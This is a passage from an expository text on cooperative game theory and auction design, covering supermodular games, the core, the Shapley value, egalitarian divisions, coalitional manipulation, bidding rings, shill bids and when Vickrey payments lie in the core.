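The last row is the *Shapley value*, the average of the marginal vectors over all orders. Since any average of core divisions is in the core, the Shapley value of a supermodular game is in the core. In other games it can lie outside the core. Suppose a seller has one item that bidder 1 values at 10 and bidder 2 at 8. Bidder 2 adds value only when arriving after the seller and before bidder 1. This happens in one of the six orders and adds 8, so the Shapley value gives bidder 2 a payoff of 1⅓. But the seller and bidder 1 can create the full 10 without bidder 2, so every core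 division gives bidder 2 nothing.

With many players, computing the Shapley value exactly takes too long, so people estimate it from a random sample of player orders. In a supermodular game, the average over any sample is in the core, even if it is a poor estimate of the Shapley value. Players still care how the orders are drawn, because a player never receives less by arriving later. Chan, Kuang and Xue (2024), in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*, study players who have no trusted organiser to draw the order. In the simplest procedure, each player submits a sealed random ordering, everyone opens theirs, and the orderings are combined to determine the final order. A player who waits until the others have opened can see the result and refuse to open, which can leave an honest player in the worst position. Chan and colleagues calculate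 how many repeated draws keep the average close to the Shapley value when an attacker can refuse only a limited number of times.

### The corners of the core

Each marginal vector is a corner of the core. For the order 1, 2, 3, worker 1 receives v({1}), workers 1 and 2 together receive v({1, 2}), and all three together receive v(N). Only one division satisfies all three equations.

The core has no other corners. A coalition is *tight* at a core division if its members receive exactly its worth. If S and T are both tight, then so are S ∪ T and S ∩ T. The payments to S and T add up to v(S) + v(T), and the payments to S ∪ T and S ∩ T add up to the same total. Because the division is in the core, this total is at least v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T), which by supermodularity is at least v(S) + v(T). Both inequalities must therefore be equalities, so S ∪ T and S ∩ T each receive exactly their worth.

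Oyama's proof, which follows Shapley, shows that at a corner of the core, the longest possible chain of tight coalitions, each containing the one before, adds one player at a time. Suppose two players, i and j, entered at the same step, between coalitions A and B. If every tight coalition contained both or neither, a small payment in either direction between i and j would leave the division in the core, so the division would be the midpoint of two others, which a corner cannot be. If some tight coalition S contained i but not j, then adding A to S and keeping only the members of B would give another tight coalition strictly between A and B, so the chain would not be the longest. The chain is therefore an arrival order, and the corner is that order's marginal vector.

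The core of a supermodular game is therefore the *convex hull* of the marginal vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. For the three workers it is a four-sided region, because the six orders give only four different vectors. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) points out that a designer seeking the best core division by any linear measure need only check the marginal vectors. The designer can give one player as much as the core permits by putting that player last, and can favour several players to different degrees by ordering them from least to most favoured.

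Robert Weber proved that the core of every game lies inside the convex hull of its marginal vectors. Ichiishi (1981) proved the converse of Shapley's theorem in *Super-modularity*, showing that a game is supermodular if every marginal vector is in its core. The core therefore fills the hull only in supermodular games.

To see why, for any two groups S and T, we can line up the players in both first, then the rest of T, then the rest of S, then everyone else. The payments to S ∩ T, T and S ∪ T then add up to v(S ∩ T), v(T) and v(S ∪ T), so the members of S receive v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) − v(T). If this payment vector is in the core, that amount is at least v(S), which is the union-and-intersection inequality.

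### Cores without supermodularity

At a = 70, the marginal vector for the order 1, 2, 3 is (0, 70, 50). Players 1 and 3 together receive 50 but could earn 70 on their own, so they block it. By symmetry, some pair blocks each of the six marginal vectors. Yet the core is non-empty for every a up to 80, so supermodularity, though sufficient for a non-empty core, is not necessary.

*Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) allows the supermodular inequality to fail for pairs of coalitions that differ only by exchanging one player for another. Such failures arise, for example, when any group of two or more has to pay a fixed cost to communicate. The core can then be empty. It is non-empty exactly when the players' marginal contributions to the whole group add up to at least v(N). In the three-player family this means 3 × (120 − a) ≥ 120, or a ≤ 80. A designer therefore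 has to check only one set of balanced weights from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, in which every coalition that leaves out a single player has the same weight.

For these games, a single marginal vector is quick to check. It is in the core if and only if no player would receive more by moving one place forward in the order. At a = 70, player 3 receives 50 in third place and would receive 70 in second, so the vector is not in the core. *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to study games in which, for any three coalitions, at least two of the three pairs satisfy the inequality. At least one marginal vector is then in the core, and the paper shows how to choose an order that gives one.

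In one example, a design firm and a manufacturer have incompatible technical standards. Their joint project is worth 1, but coordination costs them 4 unless a systems integrator joins. If the integrator arrives last, the design firm gets 0, the manufacturer gets −3 and the integrator gets 4, so the manufacturer would rather stay out. If the integrator arrives second and the manufacturer last, the manufacturer gets 1 and the others get 0. This division is in the core.

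### Payoffs that rise as members join

Under a core division, no coalition can gain by leaving the full group. Groups often form gradually, though, and an early member may resist a newcomer who would lower their payoff. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, defines schemes that specify how every possible coalition would divide its own worth, with the requirement that no member's payoff falls when somebody joins. Such a scheme always gives the full group a core division, because the members of any coalition S would share v(S) by themselves and each of them gets at least as much in the full group.

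Every supermodular game has such a scheme. One uses the same order of arrival for every coalition, skipping absent players, and gives each member their marginal contribution. When a new member joins, the others have the same people ahead of them, and perhaps one more, so their marginal contributions cannot fall. Averaging over all orders preserves this property, so the Shapley value also gives such a scheme. In the firm, worker 1 gets 20 alone, 40 with worker 2, 30 with worker 3 and 50 with both. The nucleolus does not have this property, as Sonmez (2014) shows in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*.

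Markets with competition on both sides usually have no such scheme. Sprumont proved this for every housing market with at least two buyers and two sellers in which each buyer could gain by trading with each seller, according to Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels, in *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games*. Suppose there are two buyers and two sellers, and any buyer-seller pair can create a gain of 1. If one seller faces both buyers, the core gives the seller the entire gain, because the buyers compete to trade. Each of the four people is alone on their side of the market in some group of three and receives 1 there. A scheme in which newcomers never hurt anyone would therefore have to pay each person at least 1 when all four are present, but together they create only 2. The core of this market is non-empty and stays so whoever leaves, but some people would lose from an additional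 trader.

### The most equal core division

The core of the firm ranges from (80, 0, 0) to (20, 40, 20), so a designer still has to choose a division, and one natural criterion is equality. A division *Lorenz-dominates* another with the same total if, for every number k, its k poorest members together receive at least as much, and for some k they receive more. Dutta and Ray proved that the core of a supermodular game contains one division that Lorenz-dominates every other division in the core, even though many pairs of divisions are not comparable in this way.

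Their procedure finds the coalition with the highest worth per member, taking the largest if there is a tie, and pays each member that average. It then recalculates what the remaining players would add to that coalition, and repeats. In the firm, workers 1 and 2 receive 30 each, because their average as a pair is higher than the 26⅔ for all three workers or the 20 for worker 1 alone. Worker 3 then adds 20 and keeps it. The two most productive workers pay the whole set-up cost, whereas under the Shapley value, (50, 20, 10), the least productive worker also pays part of it.

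Equal pay of 26⅔ would be outside the core, because workers 1 and 2 would together receive only 53⅓ and could earn 60. In Dutta and Ray's egalitarian solution, one player receives more than another only if any transfer from the richer to the poorer would take the division out of the core (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2021, *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games*). Here, any transfer to worker 3 would leave workers 1 and 2 with less than 60.

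If a game is not supermodular, its core may have no most equal division. Dutta and Ray give a four-player game whose core is the line segment from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1½, 1½, 2½, 4½). The poorest player receives more in the second division, 1½ instead of 1, but the three poorest players together receive less, 5½ instead of 6. Someone who cares about equality would need a further principle to choose between the two divisions.

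### Gains, costs and auctions

The inequality changes direction when players share a cost. Let c(S) be the cost of serving the group S, and let v(S) be what its members save by sharing, which is the sum of their separate costs minus c(S). The separate costs contribute the same amount to both sides of the union-and-intersection inequality, since a player who belongs to both groups counts twice on each side. They cancel, and the minus sign in front of c(S) reverses what is left. The savings are supermodular exactly when the cost is *submodular*, meaning that

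c(S) + c(T) ≥ c(S ∪ T) + c(S ∩ T), for all S and T.

Suppose that hiring a lorry costs 60, however many of three neighbours use it. The first user adds 60 to the cost, and the second and third add nothing, so marginal costs fall. Compared with hiring separately, one neighbour saves 0, two save 60 and three save 120, which is the three-player game at a = 60. A cost division is in the core if it covers the total and no coalition pays more than serving that coalition alone would cost. Here the core contains every split of the 60 in which nobody pays a negative amount.

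Terminology varies between papers. *On the Convexity of Independent Set Games* (2019) calls a game *concave* when the supermodular inequality is reversed. In Shapley and Shubik's markets, "concave" instead describes how one trader values quantities of goods. Sprumont's property also reverses when the game is about costs. In *Population Monotonicity in Newsvendor Games*, a member's share of the cost must fall as the group grows.

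Auctions cause the most confusion. In an example from Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, a seller s has two goods. Buyer 1 values the first at 60, the second at 20 and the pair at 80. Buyer 2 wants only the second and values it at 40. The best allocation gives each buyer one good, for a total of 100. With W for worth, W(s,1) = 80 and W(s,2) = 40. These two coalitions overlap only in the seller, so supermodularity would require

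W(s,1) + W(s,2) ≤ W(N) + W(s).

The left side is 120 and the right side is 100. Buyer 1 adds 80 to the seller alone but only 60 to the seller and buyer 2 together, because the buyers compete for the second good. Such competition is normal in auctions, so most auction games are not supermodular. They are not submodular either, because the seller adds nothing to an empty group but, in this example, adds 100 to the two buyers.

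The core consists of the divisions of the 100 in which buyer 1 gets between 0 and 60, buyer 2 gets between 0 and 20, and the seller gets the rest, which is at least 20. The line-up procedure can give payoffs outside the core. If the seller arrives first, then buyer 1, then buyer 2, they get 0, 80 and 20 respectively. The seller and buyer 2 can block this division because together they get 20 but could create 40.

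Maniyar shows that raising the worth of the seller alone from 0 to 20 makes the example supermodular. Both sides of the inequality then equal 120. The core stays the same because the seller already receives at least 20 in every core division. Dutta and Ray's theorem then applies, and the most equal core division gives 40 to the seller, 40 to buyer 1 and 20 to buyer 2.

In an auction, W is submodular over bidders if, in groups that include the seller, each bidder adds less as other bidders join. This condition is enough for the core to contain the outcome of *Vickrey payments*, which leave each bidder a payoff equal to their marginal contribution to the whole group.

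| Setting | Function to check | Required property | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a gain | Worth of each coalition | Supermodular | Paying each player what they add on arrival gives a core division |
| Sharing a cost | Cost of serving each coalition | Submodular | Charging each player the cost they add on arrival gives a core division |
| Auction with one seller | Worth of the seller together with each set of bidders | Submodular over bidders | Vickrey payments give a core outcome |

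## Leaving together and misreporting together

The core tests only for blocking, in which a coalition leaves and trades by itself. Participants in a mechanism can also coordinate false reports, enter under several names, pay rivals to bid low, or switch strategies together.

### The reported core and the true core

The *reported core* is the core that the auctioneer computes from participants' reports, and the *true core* is the one computed from their actual values. Day and Milgrom call an auction *core-selecting* if its outcome is in the reported core for every possible set of reports, true or false.

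The first-price auction of one item, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid, is core-selecting because the seller receives the whole reported worth. But a bidder who bids their full value gains nothing from winning, so every bidder has a reason to bid less. Suppose the item is worth 10 to bidder 1 and 8 to bidder 2, and they bid 5 and 4. The price of 5 is in the reported core but not in the true core, because the seller and bidder 2 would both be better off trading with each other at 6.

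The second-price auction of one item is also core-selecting, and it is strategy-proof. If everyone bids honestly, the reported core and the true core are the same, but bidders who act as a group can still have a reason to bid dishonestly.

### Coordinated false reports

Suppose the members of a coalition submit false reports together while everyone else's reports stay the same.

- A mechanism is *weakly group strategy-proof* if this never makes every member strictly better off.
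- It is *strongly group strategy-proof* if, whenever one member becomes strictly better off, another becomes strictly worse off.

The strong form implies the weak form, which implies strategy-proofness because a coalition can have just one member. Many papers, including the two by Hagen discussed below, use "group strategy-proof" for the strong form.

The second-price auction is only weakly group strategy-proof. With values of 10 and 8 again, if bidder 2 bids 0, bidder 1 pays nothing instead of 8 and bidder 2 is no worse off, so the strong form fails. The weak form holds because only one member of a coalition can win the item, and the others get nothing, which is no better than they would do by bidding honestly. By contrast, Hagen (2019) points out in *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* that offering the item to one chosen person at a fixed price is strongly group strategy-proof.

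*Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal 2020) proves the weak form for a family of auctions that includes the one, completed in 2017, in which the US government bought broadcast rights from television stations. The auctioneer lowers the prices it offers the stations round by round, and a station can leave for good whenever its price falls. The first member of a coalition to depart from honest bidding either leaves while the price is still worth accepting or stays when it is too low. Neither makes that member better off, so the members cannot all gain. The strong form fails because a losing station can change a winner's price.

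With Vickrey payments for several items, even the weak form can fail. Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, describe a buyer who needs 800 megawatts of power. Supplier 1 can provide 400 for $100, supplier 2 can provide 400 for $400, and supplier 3 can provide all 800 for $600. Vickrey payments give each winner their reported cost plus the amount by which their presence lowers the total cost. If all three report honestly, suppliers 1 and 2 win, receive $200 and $500, and make $100 each. If suppliers 1 and 2 both report a cost of $0, each receives $600, because if either were absent, the buyer would need supplier 3 at $600. Their profits rise to $500 and $200 without any payment between them.

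### Houses that people already own

A *serial dictatorship* allocates houses without payments. People take turns in a fixed order, each choosing their favourite remaining house. The rule is strongly group strategy-proof when nobody is indifferent between two houses. Suppose a coalition submits false reports that leave no member worse off. The first member to choose already gets their favourite available house by reporting honestly, so they must get the same house under the false reports. The next member then has the same houses to choose from as under honest reports, and the same reasoning applies to each later member, so nobody gains. *Sequential dictatorships*, in which earlier choices can determine who chooses next, are also group strategy-proof, and *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) extends this to any constraint on which allocations are possible.

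This guarantee does not protect owners. Suppose Ann owns house A, Ben owns house B, and both prefer A. If Ben chooses first, he takes A and Ann gets B. Ann would rather keep A, so she blocks the outcome as a coalition of one. *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (2025) describes the core in such markets as a way to model property rights, such as a tenant's right to stay put.

In this setting, a designer can test for group manipulation by checking one person at a time. A rule is *non-bossy* if nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves. Feng and Coreno (2024), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, credit Pápai with showing that strong group strategy-proofness is equivalent to strategy-proofness plus non-bossiness when preferences over houses are strict. The second-price auction is bossy, since a losing bidder can change the winner's price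 and still lose.

According to *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026), the equivalence fails when some houses are identical, and a version of non-bossiness about people's welfare has to replace the original. For example, a rule that lets one person's report decide which of two identical houses each neighbour gets is bossy, but nobody can gain from this power.

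### One participant under several names

Karaca and colleagues call a bidder a *shill bidder* if it profits more from entering several bids under different names than from one honest bid. In the power example, suppose supplier 3's only rival is a company that could provide all 800 megawatts for $700. The company would lose with an honest bid, but if it enters as two suppliers of 400 megawatts, each with a reported cost of $0, it wins and collects $1,200.

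Group strategy-proofness does not cover a bidder who uses several names, because its definition takes the list of participants as given. The core also treats each name as a separate player. However, Day and Milgrom proved that core-selecting auctions limit what a bidder can gain from shills.

A bidder's use of an extra name need not change the price. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, by Marshall and Marx, examines Russian oil and gas lease auctions, which required at least two registered bidders. Many two-bidder auctions ended after a single bid, and many of the bidders in them never won a lease. Marshall and Marx infer that a single bidder had often registered twice or arranged for an agent to register.

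### Rings and side payments

A *ring* is a group of bidders who agree to limit competition among themselves and share the savings. In the second-price auction with values of 10 and 8, honest bidding gives a price of 8, which is in the core. But the two bidders can agree that bidder 2 will bid 0 and that they will split the 8 saved. Bidder 1 then pays nothing to the seller and 4 to bidder 2, so each bidder gains 4 compared with honest bidding. The core conditions do not include this gain because a coalition without the seller is worth zero.

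The price of 0 is in the reported core, because the auctioneer sees bids of 10 and 0 and has no evidence that anyone but the high bidder would pay. In the true core, the seller gets at least 8. The seller could break up the ring by selling to bidder 2 for 2, which would leave bidder 2 with 6 instead of 4. But a seller who sees a bid of 0 has no reason to make that offer.

Marshall and Marx explain why second-price auctions suit a bidding ring. The ring's highest-value member bids their true value, so the other members cannot gain by breaking the agreement and bidding against them. In a first-price auction, that member has to bid low for the ring to save anything, and another member could then outbid them.

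A bidding ring can break down if the winner doesn't pay the other members. At a US government timber sale in 1985, three companies agreed that one would win and give the other two some of the logs. The winner never shared them, and the head of one of the other companies became the government's main witness at trial. Marshall and Marx suggest that auctioneers withhold the identities of registered bidders. This can discourage rings from forming because it can make it easier for a winner to avoid paying the other members.

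Group strategy-proofness does not rule out such bargains, because one member may accept a loss in return for a payment. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) defines a mechanism as *reallocation-proof* if no coalition can raise its members' total payoff by misreporting together and then exchanging money or goods. When a buyer purchases identical units from suppliers whose costs are unknown, the only reallocation-proof mechanisms set a price per unit in advance and let each supplier choose a quantity, possibly with fixed lump-sum payments. If one supplier's report could change another's price, the other could bribe that supplier to misreport, and if prices differed, suppliers could resell to one another. Under these mechanisms, the buyer cannot control the total quantity and may get nothing.

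### Why honest payment schemes fail against groups

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, study a government deciding whether to carry out a public project. Each person has a value for the project, which is negative if it would harm them. An efficient scheme carries out the project exactly when the values add up to zero or more.

Green and Laffont had already proved that every efficient scheme in which honesty is always best for each individual has the same form, called a *Groves mechanism*. If the project goes ahead, person i receives the sum of everyone else's reported values plus an amount hᵢ, which depends only on other people's reports. If not, person i receives only hᵢ. A negative amount is a tax. Vickrey payments are a special case.

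No Groves mechanism makes honesty always best for two agents who can pay each other. They care only about their total payoff, so honesty is always best for them only if all their joint reports that lead to the same decision bring them the same total payment. Otherwise, some pairs would lie to get the larger payment.

With everyone else's reports fixed, the pair receives h₁ + h₂ if the project is rejected, where h₁ depends on person 2's report and h₂ on person 1's. For any two reports by person 2, person 1 can report a value low enough that the project is rejected either way, so h₁ must be the same for both. Hence h₁ is constant, and so is h₂ by the same argument. If the project goes ahead, the pair receives the sum of its members' reports plus an amount it cannot affect, so it can gain by exaggerating.

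Green and Laffont extend the result to coalitions of any fixed size above one. For example, even if the designer knows that only groups of five can collude, no efficient scheme deters misreporting by both individuals and those groups.

Groups can sometimes gain by misreporting together, even without side payments. Suppose three people value the project at −3, +1 and +1. Under Vickrey payments with honest reports, the government rejects it. If the two supporters each report +3, it goes ahead and neither pays anything, because the project would have passed without either one's report. But lying is risky, because if the opponent had reported −5, each supporter's report would have changed the decision, and each would have paid 2 for a project worth 1 to them.

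This risk makes small conspiracies less attractive in large populations. Green and Laffont assume that values are independent draws from a normal distribution and that conspirators do not know the other reports. They show that, as the population grows, it becomes unlikely that any coalition smaller than about the sixth root of the population (ten people in a million) can gain more than a fixed amount per member. The paper's introduction gives the square root, but the calculation in its proof supports the sixth root. Green and Laffont expect larger coalitions to have trouble enforcing their agreements and escaping detection.

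Known coalitions are easier to handle, since the designer can treat each as a single participant. Hagen's 2023 paper mentions later schemes for cases in which each participant belongs to one fixed coalition that the designer does not know. In these schemes, participants report their coalitions as well as their preferences.

### Joint changes of strategy

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no coalition can change its members' strategies so that all of them gain while the other players keep theirs. Weak group strategy-proofness therefore means that honest reporting is a strong Nash equilibrium, whatever the participants' true preferences.

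*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can talk but cannot make binding commitments. A *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* only has to withstand joint deviations that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how strong Nash equilibrium differs from coalition-proof equilibrium. Suppose two bidders each choose between a high and a low bid. They get 1 each if both bid low and 0 each if both bid high. If only one bids high, that bidder gets 2 and the other gets −1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to bid high. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium because both would gain by bidding low together. It is still coalition-proof because, once they had agreed to bid low, either could gain by going back to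 a high bid.

Some games have neither kind of equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, give a coin game in which players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3 if all three coins match, and each lose a penny to player 3 otherwise. In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 can gain by changing their choices together.

A coalition that changes its strategies still plays by the mechanism's rules, while a blocking coalition leaves with its own resources. Honest reporting under the serial dictatorship is a strong Nash equilibrium, but Ann still wants to leave with her house.

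### Changing the game from within

A coalition may also be able to influence the worths used to divide the players' gains. Suppose all three players together earn 120. Players 1 and 3 earn 100 as a pair, each of the other pairs earns 70, player 1 alone earns 30, and the others earn nothing alone. The only core division is (50, 20, 50). Now players 1 and 2 agree to report that player 1 needs player 2 to earn the 30. Their worth as a pair is still 70, but player 1 alone now appears to earn 0, and players 1 and 3 appear to earn 70. The reported game is symmetric, so the nucleolus gives each player 40. Players 1 and 2 now get 80 together instead of 70.

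Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, study changes of this kind. The coalition's own worth, the worth of every group of outsiders, and whatever outsiders add to any part of the coalition must all stay the same. They call a division rule *reallocation-proof* if no such change raises the coalition's total payoff. Hagen uses the same name for a different property. Basteck and Huettner also require that a coalition never gain when its own worth falls and all other worths stay the same.

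Except in two-player games, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets both requirements while dividing exactly v(N), paying interchangeable players equally and giving nothing to players who never add anything. An outsider's Shapley value depends only on that player's marginal contributions. The agreement changes neither these nor the total, so the coalition's share stays the same. In the example, players 1 and 2 get 80 between them before and after their agreement. But the Shapley value before the agreement is (55, 25, 40), which players 1 and 3 block because it gives them 95 and they could earn 100 together.

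The immunity ends when a coalition can also change how much outsiders appear to add. In an advertising example from Basteck and Huettner, email adverts alone score −10, and email with display adverts scores 1, so display adds 11. The managers of email and search adverts credit 12 of their joint score to email alone, which raises its score to 2. They gain nothing if the score for email with display also rises by 12. But if that score stays at 1, display appears to subtract 1, and the combined Shapley value of email and search rises by 2. In games with three or more players, equal division of v(N) is the only rule that treats interchangeable players equally, pays out all of v(N) and prevents coalitions from gaining through these broader changes.

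### Deviations and the tests that catch them

Some tests imply one another in particular settings, such as exchanges of owned goods and certain cost-sharing problems, but the examples here show that this does not hold in general.

| Deviation | Test that catches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving to trade separately | Core, computed from true values | Ann would rather keep her own house |
| False report by one participant | Strategy-proofness | A first-price bidder bids less than their value |
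| Joint false reports from which every member gains | Weak group strategy-proofness | Two power suppliers both report a cost of $0 |
| Joint false reports from which some gain and none lose | Strong group strategy-proofness | The losing bidder lowers a bid from 8 to 0 |
| Joint false reports with side payments | Hagen's reallocation-proofness | Two bidders share the 8 they save |
| Bidding under several names | Comparison of one honest bid with bids under several names | A $700 supplier enters as two $0 suppliers |
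| Joint change of strategy | Strong Nash equilibrium, or coalition-proof Nash equilibrium if the change must be self-enforcing | Two bidders agree to bid low |
| Changing the worths from within | Basteck and Huettner's reallocation-proofness | Players 1 and 2 describe player 1's 30 as joint earnings |

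## When Vickrey payments lie in the core

A designer may want an auction to be strategy-proof, so that no bidder gains from a false report, and its outcome to be in the core, so that no group gains from a separate deal. If the designer also wants the goods to go where their total value is highest, only one set of payments can work. William Vickrey proposed these payments for identical goods in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended them to other settings in the 1970s.

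### What each winner pays

Every bidder reports a value for each package of goods, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Bidder i then pays

pᵢ = (the most the other bidders could get from the goods if i were absent) − (what the other bidders get in the chosen allocation).

The payment is the loss that bidder i's presence causes the others, so a losing bidder pays nothing. When the goods are identical and each extra unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before, a bidder who wins two units pays the sum of the others' two highest rejected bids. If those bids are 12 and 11, the bidder pays 23.

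To see why honesty is always best, write the bidder's payoff as

Under Vickrey payments, bidder i's payoff is i's true value for the package received, plus what the others get in the chosen allocation, minus the most the others could get without i.

Bidder i cannot affect the last term. If i reports honestly, the auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximizes the first bracket. A false report can change the allocation but cannot make the bracket larger.

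Let W be the worth of a coalition, as in the earlier auctions, and let W(N − i) be the worth of everyone except bidder i. With honest reports, the first bracket equals W(N) and the last term equals W(N − i). The bidder's payoff is therefore

mᵢ = W(N) − W(N − i),

which is the bidder's marginal contribution to the whole group. The seller receives W(N) minus the sum of these amounts.

Maniyar explains why no strategy-proof rule other than Vickrey's can always reach the core. A core outcome is efficient, so the rule must be a Groves mechanism. Bidder i then pays an amount that depends only on the other bidders' reports, minus the total value the others get. Suppose bidder i places no value on any package. Its payoff in the core is zero, so its payment is zero, and the amount must equal W(N − i). Since this amount doesn't depend on bidder i's report, the payments are always Vickrey payments.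 The argument assumes that each bidder's possible values form a convex set that includes zero for every package.

### The highest payoff in the core

Ausubel and Milgrom proved that a bidder's Vickrey payoff is also the bidder's highest payoff in the core. If bidder i receives more than mᵢ, everyone else together receives less than W(N) − mᵢ = W(N − i). They could earn W(N − i) without bidder i, so they block.

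One core outcome gives bidder i exactly mᵢ, the seller W(N − i), and the other bidders nothing. A coalition that contains both the seller and bidder i receives W(N), and a coalition that contains the seller but not bidder i receives W(N − i), so neither could earn more alone. A coalition without the seller can earn nothing alone.

If the Vickrey outcome is in the core, it is the best core outcome for every bidder and the worst for the seller. If it is outside the core, every core outcome gives each bidder at most their Vickrey payoff and gives at least one bidder less, so the seller's revenue is higher in every core outcome than in the Vickrey outcome.

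### Two items and a price of zero

The earlier two-item auction shows how low the revenue can be. Bidder 1 offers 10 for the pair only. Bidders 2 and 3 each offer 10 for one item, and each wins one.

Without bidder 2, the other bidders could get at most 10 from the two items. Bidder 3 already gets 10 in the chosen allocation, so bidder 2 causes the others no loss and pays nothing. Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason, and the seller collects nothing for two items that bidder 1 would buy for 10.

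Day and Milgrom point out two ways to exploit this. The seller can disqualify bidder 3, which leaves two bidders who each offer 10, and whichever one wins pays 10. Sellers can often do this because many auctioneers finish checking bidders' qualifications only after they have received the bids. A buyer who wanted both items would have to pay 10 to beat bidder 1, but could pay nothing by entering as bidders 2 and 3.

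The rule can also discourage useful mergers. If bidders 2 and 3 were separate firms and merged before the auction, their price would rise from 0 to 10, so they would gain only if the merger raised the value of the two items to them by more than 10.

Bidders who would lose with honest bids can also profit by changing their bids together. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) gives an example in which A and B each value one item at 5, and C values the pair at 20. With honest bids, C wins and pays 10. If A and B each bid 100 for one item, they both win and pay nothing. The seller's revenue falls from 10 to 0, and the items go to bidders who value them at a total of 10 instead of 20.

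### Buyers are substitutes

To find exactly when the Vickrey outcome is in the core, it helps to restate the core as a list of limits on what bidders receive. Take any coalition that includes the seller, and let T be the bidders it leaves out. The coalition must receive at least W(N − T). Everyone together receives W(N), so the bidders in T can receive at most

m_T = W(N) − W(N − T),

which is the loss in worth if all of T leave. A coalition without the seller is worth nothing, so it requires only that its bidders not end up with negative payoffs. A division of W(N) is therefore in the core if and only if no bidder gets less than zero and every group T of bidders gets at most m_T in total.

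Vickrey payments give the members of T the sum of their separate marginal contributions. The Vickrey outcome is therefore in the core if and only if

(the sum of mᵢ over the members of T) ≤ m_T, for every group T of bidders.

When this holds, *buyers are substitutes*. Maniyar credits the equivalence to Sushil Bikhchandani and Joseph Ostroy (2002).

In the two-item auction, bidders 2 and 3 each have a marginal contribution of 10. Removing both bidders reduces the total value by only 10, because the seller can still sell both items to bidder 1. The Vickrey payoffs of bidders 2 and 3 add up to 20, but the core allows them at most 10 together.

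The number m_T is also the Vickrey payoff the members of T would receive if they bid as one. Buyers are therefore substitutes exactly when no group of bidders would lose by combining its bids. This is why the same auction penalises a merger and rewards a buyer who enters under two names.

The condition has one inequality for each group, but Karaca and colleagues prove that a designer needs to check only those for groups of winners. A losing bidder has a payoff of zero, and adding that bidder to T cannot lower m_T. In an auction with two winners, the designer therefore needs to check only one inequality beyond those for single bidders.

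### When the designer does not know who will bid

Buyers who are substitutes in one auction may no longer be substitutes if one of them is absent. Suppose a fourth bidder, who also offers 10 for one item, joins the two-item auction. The seller can now create a value of 20 even if any one bidder leaves, so every bidder's marginal contribution is zero. The two winners pay 10 each, and the outcome is in the core. Without the fourth bidder, the price falls from 10 to 0.

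Ausubel and Milgrom showed that the Vickrey outcome is in the core for every possible set of participating bidders if and only if coalition worth is submodular over bidders, meaning that a bidder never adds more as others join.

For one direction, suppose the members of T leave one at a time. The first to leave reduces worth by their marginal contribution. Each later member leaves a smaller group, to which they contributed at least as much as to the full group. The total loss m_T is therefore at least the sum of the members' individual marginal contributions.

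For the other direction, suppose worth is not submodular. Then in some set of bidders that includes i and j, bidder i adds more when j is present than when j is absent. If only that set takes part, the marginal contributions of i and j add up to more than the loss from removing both. Their Vickrey payoffs therefore total more than the core allows, and the seller and the remaining bidders can block the outcome.

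### Goods that replace one another

A designer usually knows something about bidders' values for goods but cannot observe the worth of every coalition, so the useful condition is one on values, that goods are *gross substitutes*. This means that raising the prices of some goods never reduces a bidder's demand for the others. Bidder 1's values violate this condition. At prices of 4 and 4, bidder 1 buys both items. If the price of one rises to 7, the pair costs 11 and bidder 1 buys neither, although the other item still costs 4.

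If goods are gross substitutes for every bidder, worth is submodular over bidders. Ausubel and Milgrom's intuition is that a new bidder who takes some goods affects the existing bidders like a rise in the prices of those goods, so they want the remaining goods more. A larger group therefore loses more value by giving up any given package to a newcomer, and the newcomer adds less to its worth.

In the two-item auction, the Vickrey payments lie in the core if bidder 1 would pay 5 for each item instead of 10 for the pair only. Without bidder 2, bidders 1 and 3 would get a total value of 15 from the items, and bidder 3 gets 10 in the chosen allocation. Bidder 2 therefore pays the difference, 5, and so does bidder 3 by the same calculation. The seller receives 10, and no coalition can block the outcome.

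Ausubel and Milgrom also proved a converse for auctions of distinct goods with at least four potential bidders. Suppose bidders may have any *additive* values, meaning that a package is worth the sum of its parts. If the designer also allows even one valuation that violates gross substitutes, the other bidders can have values that put the Vickrey outcome outside the core.

Vickrey payments can fall outside the core even when the competitors are less extreme. Suppose bidder 1 still offers 10 for the pair and nothing for one item. Bidder 2 values each item at 5, and bidder 3 values only the first item, at 8. The first item goes to bidder 3 and the second to bidder 2, for a total value of 13. Bidder 3 pays 5 and bidder 2 pays 2, so the seller collects 7. The seller and bidder 1 could create 10 together, which is more than the 7 they now receive, so the outcome is not in the core.

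Under the same assumption about additive values, gross substitutes is also necessary and sufficient for three other guarantees in a Vickrey auction. An extra bidder never lowers the seller's revenue, no bidder gains from bidding under several names, and bidders who would lose if they bid honestly cannot gain by misreporting together. A group that includes a winner can still profit from colluding, even in a second-price auction of one item.

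### When a buyer pays the sellers

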